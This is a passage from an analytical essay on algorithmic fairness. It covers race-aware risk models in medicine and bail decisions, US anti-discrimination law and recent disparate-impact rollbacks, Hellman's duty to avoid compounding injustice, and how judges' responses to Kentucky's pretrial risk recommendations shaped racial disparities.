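| Disease | Recommendation | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with or without race | Benefit per 10,000 people without race | Extra benefit from using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statins | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
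| Breast cancer | Preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Using race to decide whom to screen for diabetes brings small gains because the patients whose recommendations change are close to the screening threshold. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, the average gain was worth about $1.50 per person if a screening cost $100. Asian patients gained nearly $8 each, and black and Hispanic patients gained almost nothing.

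Using race in the model matters more when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of patients at highest risk could get statins, many of those who missed out would have benefited substantially, so it would matter more to rank patients correctly. Using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 black patients to a benefit of 533. These estimates assume that the race-aware models are right, so they measure how much using race would help if it improved the predictions, but don't test whether it does.

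The reassuring part of these results does not apply to courts. A patient whose risk is close to the threshold loses little from either decision, but it matters a great deal to a defendant close to the threshold whether they are jailed or sent home. However, there is less evidence that race would improve predictions in court, and it did not in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model for Broward County. Hellman's examples from criminal justice are possibilities that a county would have to test on its own data.

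### The case against race as an input

Adjusting for race can go wrong, as it did in kidney care. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a standard formula raised estimates of kidney function by about 16% for black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Medical societies have since removed race from several tools. The American Heart Association released equations for heart risk that leave it out, and *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 a panel of lung specialists advised against considering race.

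Racial categories are also crude. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes software whose options for a patient's race were "Black, White, or other," which left doctors to ask or guess.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common objections to using race in medical predictions: race is a social rather than biological category, nobody has shown that it causes the disease, using it may worsen inequality, and many people find it offensive. The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors have questioned all four. The first two are weak objections to using race for prediction, since a fact can predict an outcome without causing it. In the cancer study, race helped partly because of gaps in patients' records, which have nothing to do with biology.

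Whether using race in a model worsens inequality depends on the model. Using it delayed care for black patients with kidney disease, but would bring more black patients in for cancer screening. The offense that using race can cause matters most when the benefit is small. If using race gains $1.50 per patient but makes some patients trust their doctors less, leaving it out may be better for everyone's health.

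Using race in a model can also worsen the effect of biased labels. If police arrest black offenders more often than white ones, a model that uses race to predict arrests will learn to raise black defendants' scores. Coots et al. and Zink et al. both warn about biased labels. Separate tracks can correct for an unreliable input, such as past drug arrests, only if the outcome label is reliable.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

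American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, whether by using the trait openly or by deliberately using a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than others, regardless of intent. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

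The Constitution binds only government bodies and forbids only disparate treatment. When a government classifies people by race, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, a test that few policies pass. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

Hellman concentrates on the Constitution because her main examples are bail and parole. She argues that a county does not violate the Constitution by choosing a score for its predictive parity, even if it knows that error rates will differ by race. The Supreme Court asks whether a government adopted a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" that effect. For the same reason, a county could choose error ratio parity and give up predictive parity. Whether it may put race into the model is a difficult question.

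The legal scholar Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), points out that the law generally works as a side constraint rather than something to balance against other goals. A county cannot make up for even a little illegal discrimination with greater accuracy, so the law rules out some of the available models. If it rules out the race-aware ones, the result can be less accurate and less fair, as it was for black defendants with a drug arrest. Some of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy may therefore come from the law.

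### The census and the suspect description

Hellman's legal argument rests on two situations in which courts have let governments use racial categories without applying strict scrutiny. One is the census, where the plaintiffs in *Morales v. Daley* (2000) objected to having to state their race or risk a fine. A federal district court in Texas upheld the question, distinguishing between collecting information and using it to treat people differently. The answers have large but indirect effects, since governments use them to draw voting districts and distribute money. Hellman concludes that a racial classification counts as disparate treatment only if it has a "proximate," or fairly direct, effect on people.

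The other situation is the police search in *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000). A crime victim in a New York town had described her attacker as a black man, and police questioned and searched the town's black residents. A federal appeals court held that this did not violate the residents' right to equal protection. According to Hellman, the police relied on the generalization that witnesses' descriptions are usually worth following. If they had stopped black men without any description, she argues, they would have relied on a generalization that black people are more likely to commit crimes. She concludes that using race within a generalization is disparate treatment only if the generalization is about a racial group.

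Hellman thinks a model with separate tracks passes both tests. Race affects a defendant only indirectly, by determining whether the model uses information about his housing. And the model generalizes about what unstable housing predicts for people of a given race, not about the race itself.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on either situation. It declined to hear *Brown* and a similar case from Virginia, in which police had asked young black men for DNA samples. Hellman admits that she is looking for a consistent principle in a body of law that may not have one. She concludes that the legality of race-aware models is an open question and that courts should be receptive to them.

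### Two defendants with the same record

The comparison with the census is the weaker part of the argument, because nobody's answer on a census form decides what happens to that person. In the drug-arrest example, a defendant's recorded race directly affects whether he stays in jail. A white defendant with an arrest stays in jail, while a black defendant with the same record goes home. If a clerk had recorded the white defendant as black, he would have gone home too.

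The distinction between generalizing about a race and generalizing about some other fact is also hard to maintain in a real model. In the cancer study, black participants without a known family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants. Multiplying this odds ratio by the difference in the weight of family history (1.376 × 0.564) gives 0.78, so black participants with a known family history had about 22% lower odds than white participants with one. But 94% of the black participants reported no known family history, and for them the model raises the estimated risk because they are black, even though it seems to generalize about family history, as Hellman recommends. Some of the increase makes up for missing records and some reflects higher rates of cancer from other causes, and the model cannot separate the two.

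A suspect description concerns a particular person whom somebody saw. A risk model that uses race scores a defendant by what other people of his race did, which looks more like the profiling that Hellman contrasts with *Brown*. Huq is more sympathetic to comparing the two, since both rely on historical facts about crime.

Hellman could draw some support from the Loomis case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it makes the score more accurate. But Loomis argued that the score denied him due process, not that it treated him unequally, and courts review classifications by sex less strictly than classifications by race.

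### The firefighters' exam

Some scholars think the law bars designers from even changing a model to reduce a racial disparity. They rely on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam, and very few minority candidates scored well enough to be eligible. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

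Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who later wrote about abstraction traps, take this to mean that an employer who has started using a hiring model may not change it after discovering a disparate impact. Hellman disagrees, following the legal scholar Pauline Kim. The firefighters were identifiable people who had spent time and money preparing for the exam, and the city took away something they had earned. An employer who changes a model for future applicants takes nothing from any particular person. Hellman adds that Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the decision in *Ricci*, had elsewhere approved of choosing school sites to attract pupils of different races, which requires awareness of race.

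Nachbar proposes treating the replacement of a model as two decisions, rejecting the old model and adopting the new one, because the law applies differently to each. This gives institutions more freedom than Barocas and Selbst's reading does. An employer might have good legal grounds to drop a model with a large racial disparity and still have to show that the new one doesn't treat applicants differently because of race.

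### What has changed since 2020

When Hellman wrote, the Supreme Court still allowed universities to consider race in admissions under some conditions. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court said that equal protection "cannot mean one thing when applied to one individual and something else" for a person of another color. A model in which a drug arrest means something different for white and black defendants is hard to reconcile with that statement, though the case did not concern risk scores.

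In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It required agencies to give such cases low priority and to start repealing the regulations behind them. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII's disparate-impact provision remains law, and workers can still sue under it.

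The agencies' own rules were easier to change:

- Federal funding: in December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The Department of Transportation did the same in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported.
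- Housing: the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its rules on disparate impact. The proposal was not yet final in late April, when Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, noted that repeal would leave courts to decide such cases without guidance from the agency.
- Lending: in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It took effect in July.

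The change to Title VI matters most for risk scores in criminal justice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI rules on disparate impact. Only the government could, and the Department of Justice has now said it will not. A defendant who wants to challenge a score's unequal error rates under Title VI must show intentional discrimination.

In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second lawsuit over the lending rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The month before, fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The executive order, however,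 directs the federal Attorney General to look for ways to challenge state laws on disparate impact.

None of these rules bans race-aware models, but the reasoning behind them counts against Hellman's proposal. The Department of Justice argues that disparate-impact liability pushes institutions to consider race and adjust their results, which it regards as discrimination the Constitution forbids. In a footnote, Hellman rejects the phrase "algorithmic affirmative action" for her proposal, because separate tracks do not favor anyone and only make each group's predictions as accurate as possible. A judge could accept that argument for separate tracks and still reject a model whose designers used race to narrow a gap between groups.

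Her claim that some racial classifications escape strict scrutiny has weakened more than her other premises. Lower courts decided *Morales* and *Brown*, and the Supreme Court has since described equal protection in more sweeping terms. Her reading of *Ricci* is also less secure because it relied partly on the views of Justice Kennedy, who, as she noted, had already left the Court. If strict scrutiny applied, a county would have to show that using race was necessary to achieve a compelling interest, which would be difficult given the gains researchers have measured so far.

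Hellman's claim that the Constitution permits unequal error rates if nobody intended them is as strong as it was in 2020. But a county now has less legal reason to reduce a racial disparity than it did then, and it runs a greater legal risk if it uses race to do so.

European Union data protection law prohibits organizations from processing data about race, with limited exceptions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024 and before its 2026 amendments, contained one such exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and lending. Developers could use racial data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they had to delete it once they had corrected the bias. The exception is closer to Hellman's census example than to her tracks, because it let developers use race to check a model for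 bias, whereas a model with separate tracks requires the race of each new person it scores.

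## When accurate predictions carry past injustice forward

Hellman argues that institutions can often make predictions fairer by making them more accurate, but her own work on past injustice limits this claim. Better measurement can correct inaccurate data, but a model trained on accurate data can still be unfair if injustice has shaped the world those data describe.

### Flawed records and accurate ones

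*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) illustrates the first problem with an employer who trains a hiring model on managers' reviews of past employees. If the managers rated women lower than men who did equally good work, the model will underrate female applicants. Arrest records shaped by uneven policing have the same flaw. Correcting such records makes predictions fairer and more accurate. Hellman cites Mayson's proposal that risk tools should use only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably a better guide to what people did. Some errors would remain, but Hellman expects them to fall more evenly across groups.

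Suppose a state has unjustly underfunded the schools in poor neighborhoods. Pupils there leave with fewer skills, and their exam results correctly show this. An employer who relies on the results will predict job performance well, but will also harm those pupils a second time because their schools were bad. In the published version of the paper (2023), Hellman writes that "improving the accuracy of data will not mitigate this unfairness."

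Both problems can affect the same dataset. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, the legal scholar Eidelson (2021) thinks that part of the disparity in algorithms' predictions comes from biased data and that another significant part comes from real differences produced by injustice. As institutions improve their records, those real differences will account for more of the remaining disparity.

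### The parole case

Hellman calls the second problem compounding injustice. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2018) argues for a general duty to avoid it. The chapter revives an idea from a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

On Hellman's definition, someone compounds an injustice if they add to the harm it caused the victim and take the injustice or its effects as a reason for doing so. The second condition excludes many ordinary actions. In an example Eidelson takes from the chapter, a business opens down the street from a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business makes the effects of the robbery worse, but it compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting weakness is its reason for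 opening.

Her main example concerns early release from prison. Suppose that people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and that a parole board counts this against them. The board's prediction is accurate, but the board keeps a prisoner in prison because someone wronged him. Such cases may also occur in practice. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can raise a person's score on real risk tools.

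Better prediction does not solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. A board considers 500 prisoners and releases anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 50%.

| | Suffered child abuse | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 40 | 320 |
| Risk | 60% | 20% |

If the board considers abuse, it keeps the 100 abuse victims in prison and releases everyone else. In 380 cases, its decision matches what the prisoner would go on to do, an accuracy of 76%. If it ignores abuse and knows nothing else about the prisoners, it estimates everyone's risk at 28% and releases them all, and accuracy falls to 72%.

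A perfect predictor would free the 40 abuse victims who would not reoffend, which is a gain in fairness. But the board would still detain 60% of the abuse victims and only 20% of the others. If the abuse explains the whole difference, about 40 of the 60 detained victims would have gone home had nobody abused them, an injustice that perfect accuracy does not correct.

### The steps of the argument

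Hellman's reasoning about the parole board runs as follows:

1. The prisoner suffered an injustice when he was a child.
2. That injustice made him more likely to reoffend, so his history is a sound basis for predicting what he will do.
3. If the board refuses to release him because of his history, it adds to the harm that the abuse caused.
4. The board makes the abuse its reason for acting, and so becomes partly responsible for the added harm.
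5. Anyone in that position has a moral reason to act differently.
6. The board therefore has a moral reason not to count the abuse against him.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. Hellman supports this step mainly by appealing to our reactions to cases, so a reader who feels no discomfort about the parole board has little reason to accept it.

Other reasons can outweigh the reason to avoid adding to a past injustice. Hellman considers someone whose partner is abusive, perhaps because he was abused himself. Leaving would add to the harm he has suffered, but Hellman thinks the danger of staying is a good enough reason to leave. His past still counts, for example as a reason to give him time to get help.

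A board that accepts the argument can still keep the history of abuse in its model. Jon Kleinberg and others, whom Eidelson cites, recommend that a decision maker who cares about who gets selected still predict as accurately as possible, but change how it uses the predictions. The board could keep estimating each prisoner's risk from all the facts, but require a higher risk before detaining someone whose risk comes from abuse. It could then release one such prisoner with a risk of 55% and detain another with a risk of 90%. Without the history, it might not be able to tell them apart.

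### Insurers and lenders who did nothing wrong

Hellman gives the example of Amy, whose partner abused her. Women in her position are more likely than others to die in the coming year, even if they have left their partners, so an insurer that sets prices by risk will charge her more for life insurance. Hellman accepts that the insurer is not to blame for the abuse, but she concludes that it should not charge Amy a higher rate, because its prices determine whether the abuse also costs her money.

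An insurer that acted alone could lose customers to cheaper competitors, so Hellman suggests that a law may be necessary. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 states had laws prohibiting at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

The duty is weaker, or at least easier to outweigh, in hiring. Aliyah went to one of the underfunded schools, and an employer rejects her because she lacks skills. Hellman thinks the employer compounds the injustice even if it knows nothing about her school, because it acts on a direct effect of her poor schooling. But Hellman considers the state more responsible. She also accepts that, because employers have good reasons to want skilled staff, the duty may help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their rivals.

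Lending shows why finding new predictors may not help. Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. A lender that worries about relying on income uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment, and settles on credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected these too. Low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and his chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. Hellman thinks designers may be able to find predictors that past injustice has affected less, but only if they deliberately search for them.

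### How much an institution must know

The parole board does not need to investigate, because the fact in its files is itself the injustice, but a lender usually cannot know why a particular applicant earns so little. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have. If discrimination probably explains part of the pay gap between men and women, a lender has some reason not to hold a woman's low income against her, and the more likely that explanation is, the stronger the reason.

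This means institutions don't have to trace everyone's history, but it makes the duty less precise. A lender that gives low earners the benefit of the doubt will also help people who chose to work less. If it tries to help only those who have probably suffered discrimination, it may need to consider their race or sex, which is legally risky.

It is also unclear why injustice should matter more than bad luck. Two prisoners might have the same brain injury, which makes both impulsive. One got it from a violent father and the other from falling out of a tree. They pose the same risk, and neither is responsible for his injury, but Hellman's duty to avoid compounding injustice protects only the first. She discusses a similar case, a young man named Brett whose father and brother are in prison, which raises his predicted risk. She does not rule out a duty to avoid compounding misfortune as well,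 but says she is more confident about injustice. Extending the duty to misfortune would treat the two prisoners alike, but it would also give a parole board a reason to discount almost any risk factor that a prisoner did not choose.

### Who bears the harm instead

When a decision-maker ignores a predictive fact, the risk remains. An insurer can spread the cost among its customers. Instead of charging 5 of its 100 customers an extra $400 each because of past abuse, it can charge all 100 an extra $20. A parole board cannot spread the harm of a crime this way, because each victim bears the whole harm. In the example with 500 prisoners, ignoring the history of abuse releases 40 more people who would stay out of trouble and 60 more who would commit new crimes. Some of the victims of those crimes may have suffered injustice themselves.

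This is a serious objection to ignoring the history altogether, but not to treating it as one reason among others. If the danger of staying justifies leaving an abusive partner, the danger to strangers can justify keeping a prisoner in jail. But the state can also pay for treatment or close supervision after release, an option that the person leaving may lack. This spreads much of the cost among taxpayers, as the insurer spreads the cost of Amy's premium among its customers.

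### Does it matter whether the board uses the abuse itself?

Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong and thinks Hellman's examples trouble us for other reasons. The victims in her examples are all badly off through no fault of their own, and many people think we should avoid making such people worse off, whatever caused their problems. An insurer that profits from treating the abuse Amy suffered as just another risk factor may also seem to accept that abuse.

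Eidelson changes the parole case to separate these reactions from Hellman's principle. In his version, the board gives every prisoner a personality test that measures how prone they are to violence. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse affected his personality, but the test would be just as useful in a world without such abuse. Eidelson sees nothing wrong with relying on the test. He thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous.

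*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) turns a similar distinction into a general test. It compares two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from past crime data, and the other responds to crimes recorded by cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more officers to minority neighborhoods, where segregation and poverty have led to more crime, so innocent residents there face more mistaken stops. The paper argues that both systems are equally objectionable on Hellman's account, although the first seems less fair.

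They test whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. Camera footage would pass, but past crime locations mostly would not. Without segregation and poverty, crime would be spread more evenly, though it might still cluster around bars and busy stations. If evidence fails the test, they recommend more caution about using it to punish people or restrict their freedom.

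Applied to parole, the test seems to count against using a history of abuse, since nobody would have such a history in a world without child abuse, but it allows using the personality test. Yet the prisoner may stay in jail either way because of what abuse did to him. If that outcome makes the original case troubling, Eidelson and Loi and colleagues have not removed the problem. Hellman's principle applies equally to both versions because it covers the effects of an injustice as well as the injustice itself. The drawback is that it applies very widely, since criminal records, job histories and exam results all partly reflect how other people have treated someone.

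Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a simpler principle, a duty not to cause more harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. According to Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he thinks this duty explains our reactions better. On this view, the board should hesitate to detain any victim of child abuse, even one whose risk has nothing to do with the abuse. This principle avoids the question of how the injustice must figure in the board's reasoning, but it gives up the idea that holding a wrong against its victim is especially bad. In her reply to Eidelson, Hellman suggested that their intuitions may simply differ on this point.

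### Eidelson on patterned inequality

Eidelson thinks the main problem is the future effects of selecting people by merit. He argues that inequality does special damage when it follows lines such as race or gender, and that institutions tend to preserve this "patterned inequality" when they accurately select the most qualified people.

The damage comes partly from self-confirming stereotypes. If employers know that members of a racial group have fewer skills on average, they may use race as a shortcut for judging skill and reject them. Members of the group then have less reason to acquire skills, so the difference persists. Segregation makes this worse, because people who live among others with few opportunities have fewer contacts who can help them find work. Stigma also affects how much sympathy members of the group receive. Eidelson contrasts the public response to crack cocaine in black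 communities with the later response to opioids in white ones.

This problem can arise even when predictions are accurate. If an employer knew exactly who would perform best and hired only those people, most of them might still be white men, because past disadvantages actually reduce people's skills. Eidelson would object just as strongly to the same pattern if past injustice had not caused it.

Eidelson's account and Hellman's therefore cover different cases. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but injustice is not the reason men are taller, so Hellman's duty does not apply. Eidelson can still object that the rule helps keep women out of a male occupation. Hellman's duty does apply to victims of child abuse, because they have suffered an injustice. But they do not form a visible group like a race, so Eidelson's main argument gives them little support, and he can appeal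 only to the general concern for people who are badly off.

The accounts also differ about when an institution may ignore its effect on a group. Eidelson imagines a bank whose cautious lending rules exclude most black applicants. If looser rules would lead many new borrowers to lose their homes, black people as a group might be worse off, and his argument would favor the strict rules. Hellman's reason would still apply to an applicant who would have repaid and whose weak finances came from discrimination, because refusing that applicant adds to an existing injustice even if the policy benefits the group.

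### When predictions fail disadvantaged people

Other philosophers focus on groups for whom a model works badly. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) reject both the idea that engineers should care only about performance and leave justice to policymakers, and the opposite idea that fairness is only about building just societies. According to Loi and colleagues, Lazar and Stone's principle is that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. The same gap in performance matters more where the disadvantaged group suffers greater injustice, and more still if injustice caused the gap.

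Lazar and Stone's principle often calls for better prediction, but it can also require a small loss of overall accuracy. Suppose one medical model is correct for 90% of white patients and 70% of black patients, and another is correct for 88% and 80%. If nine in ten patients are white, the second model is slightly less accurate overall, at 87.2% compared with 88%. The principle still supports using it unless the two-point loss for white patients is disproportionate to the ten-point gain for black patients. Accuracy figures alone can't determine how much loss is disproportionate, because that is a moral question.

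Grant describes a related problem, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as "evidentiary unfairness." Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the characteristics that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble find it hard to show that they differ from others in their group. For example, suppose 75 of 100 applicants in a poor neighborhood would repay a loan, compared with 90 of 100 in a rich one. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment and knows only where people live will reject the 75 reliable applicants in the poor neighborhood and lend to the 10 unreliable ones in the rich one, even though its estimates are correct for both neighborhoods.

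If the bank looked at records of rent payments, some of the 75 might be able to prove that they are reliable. Greater accuracy can therefore reduce Grant's problem, as Hellman hoped, but compounding injustice also affects people whom the bank has judged correctly, such as a borrower who would default because discrimination has kept his income low. Rent records may help him even less than an address does if low pay has also made him late with his rent.

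### Giving up a predictive fact

When Hellman's duty applies and nothing outweighs it, an institution may have to stop using a true and useful fact, or give it less weight than accuracy requires. This restricts which models the institution can use, so it can lower accuracy but not raise it. In the parole example, accuracy fell by four percentage points, and better data on abuse would not have reduced that loss.

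Accuracy may fall much less when other facts are available. Hellman proposes telling designers to look for predictors that do not pass injustice on. If such predictors exist, she argues, this restriction should barely reduce performance, and a large drop would show how much the original predictions relied on the effects of injustice. But a small drop could mean either that the designers found predictors that injustice has not affected, or that the computer replaced a history of abuse with a personality score that reflects the same abuse. To tell which, the designers would need to know what caused the differences between people, which they cannot learn from accuracy alone.

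The conflict also depends on what the institution does with its prediction. If a board used histories of abuse to decide who should get therapy, more accurate predictions would help the victims more, and the board would have no reason to ignore those histories.

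## Fairness as a property of whole systems: the framing and ripple effect traps

Whether an accurate prediction is unfair can depend on what an institution does with it, as in the parole case. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use this kind of observation to criticize the whole field for the method its papers share. They had worked in the field themselves and thought most of the individual papers were excellent on their own terms.

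### Black boxes and category errors

Abstraction, a basic method in computer science, means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, while ignoring how it works inside and where the inputs come from. Fairness researchers describe models this way. A model takes in facts about a defendant and produces a score, and researchers treat fairness as a property of the model, like accuracy.

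Selbst and colleagues reply that fairness and justice are properties of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of such a system. Calling the model fair apart from any social setting is therefore a category error, which means assigning a property to a kind of thing that cannot have it. They also call it an abstraction error, because it leaves out the social context.

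"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps that follow from abstracting away social context. Researchers fall into the framing trap when they fail to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold, and into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it. The formalism trap concerns mathematical definitions of fairness, the portability trap concerns the reuse of tools in new settings, and the solutionism trap concerns the assumption that every problem needs a technical solution.

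### Three frames

A researcher can draw the boundary of the system in three places. In the algorithmic frame, designers choose how to represent each person as data and which outcome to use as the label, then check how well the model reproduces the labels. Fairness has no meaning in this frame, because it contains only the relationship between data and labels. In the data frame, researchers also examine the inputs and outputs themselves. They may record each person's race, ask whether the labels are biased and compare error rates across groups, as ProPublica and Northpointe did. The sociotechnical frame adds the decisions of people and institutions, so researchers can measure fairness by what ultimately happens to each person.

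In a bail hearing, a risk tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. A judge considers that estimate and decides whether to release him, set bail or detain him. Fairness concerns the judge's decision.

A tool may come with a guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee depends on judges doing what the tool recommends, but some judges defer to it, some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for one group than another. If judges follow the tool only part of the time, they in effect move its threshold, and the real guarantee may be much weaker. Selbst and colleagues argue that the guarantee may be meaningless if judges' departures from the tool are biased.

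An invented example shows how this can happen. Among 100 white and 100 black defendants, 40 in each group would commit a new offense if released. In each group, a score flags 30 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60, and it recommends detaining everyone it flags. Since the base rates are equal, the score has both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Judges detain everyone the score flags, but they also detain one in five of the white defendants it recommends releasing and two in five of the black defendants. They can't tell which of these defendants would offend, so within each group they detain those who would and those who wouldn't at the same rate.

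| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends detention | 45 | 45 |
| False positive rate of the score | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate of the score | 25% | 25% |
| Judges detain | 56 | 67 |
| False positive rate of the judges' decisions | 40% | 55% |
| False negative rate of the judges' decisions | 20% | 15% |

An auditor who tested only the score would find no disparity and would overestimate accuracy. The score is 75% accurate for both groups, but the judges' decisions are 68% accurate for white defendants and 61% accurate for black defendants.

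This can happen even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose a city judge rejects half of all recommendations to release, and a rural judge accepts every one. If 80% of the black defendants and 40% of the white defendants appear in the city court, the results are those in the table.

### One recommendation, different judges

Something similar happened in Kentucky, where court officers add up points to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the formula in force from 2011 to 2013, which added 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for lacking a verified, settled local address. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard the risk level but not the points. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail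 from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk."

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for black defendants. Before the law, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of black defendants overall had avoided it.

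If every judge had followed the recommendations, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. An audit of the recommendations alone would have missed nearly two thirds of that gap.

Most of the unequal effect came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more black defendants changed their decisions less. This matters a great deal in Kentucky, where black people made up less than 5% of defendants in over half of the counties and more than 30% in a handful. The main text of the study's 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison, so the exact figures come from the earlier draft, but Megan Stevenson found the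 same pattern in 2018 with different methods.

This is strong evidence that the framing trap is real, but it doesn't settle whether the reform was unfair. Black defendants with low or moderate scores were more likely to avoid money bail than before, even though the gap between them and white defendants grew. Someone who cares most about the gap will judge the law differently from someone who cares most about how many black defendants have to pay, and including the judges in the analysis doesn't show which of them is right.

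### How a tool changes its users

Measuring how judges behave and adding that to the model may not escape the framing trap, because judges may behave differently once they have the tool. A judge who used to form her own view from a probation officer's observations about a defendant now sees a score before she decides. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and her response may change as the scores become routine.

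Defendants may react too. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of a person's friends have been arrested, and someone who knows what the question is for has a reason to lie. If the designers assumed honest answers, lies will make the score wrong. New technology also becomes part of existing conflicts within organizations. Selbst and colleagues cite sociologist Steve Barley's research on two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. In both, radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and they began to fight over the scanners too.

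The ripple effect trap also covers changes in a system's values. Criminal law recognizes at least seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A risk score serves only one of them, incapacitation, or keeping dangerous people where they can't harm others. Judges may give incapacitation more weight simply because it comes with a number.

Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence of a change in behavior, because the law added a recommendation and left the risk formula alone. Albright (2025) tests two explanations of how a recommendation might work. If it only informs judges about risk, it should have had no effect, since they could already hear the risk level. If it protects them from blame, they should have become more lenient. In Albright's model, a judge's decision depends on the cost to her of each possible mistake, and she requires money bail when:

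**chance of misconduct if released > chance that bail leads to detention × cost of detention ÷ cost of misconduct**

Suppose that bail would certainly keep the defendant in jail, and that the judge thinks misconduct would be four times as bad for her as detention. She requires bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 25%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame she expects for misconduct, her threshold rises to 50%, though she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

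Across about 131,000 cases, judges did become more lenient. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so part of the rise could have come from that. To allow for this, Albright looked at defendants near the cutoff between risk scores of 13 and 14, who pose almost the same risk but get different recommendations. The recommendation itself raised their chance of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40%. The results fit the explanation about blame, although court records don't show what the judges were thinking.

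### Judges who kept their own aims

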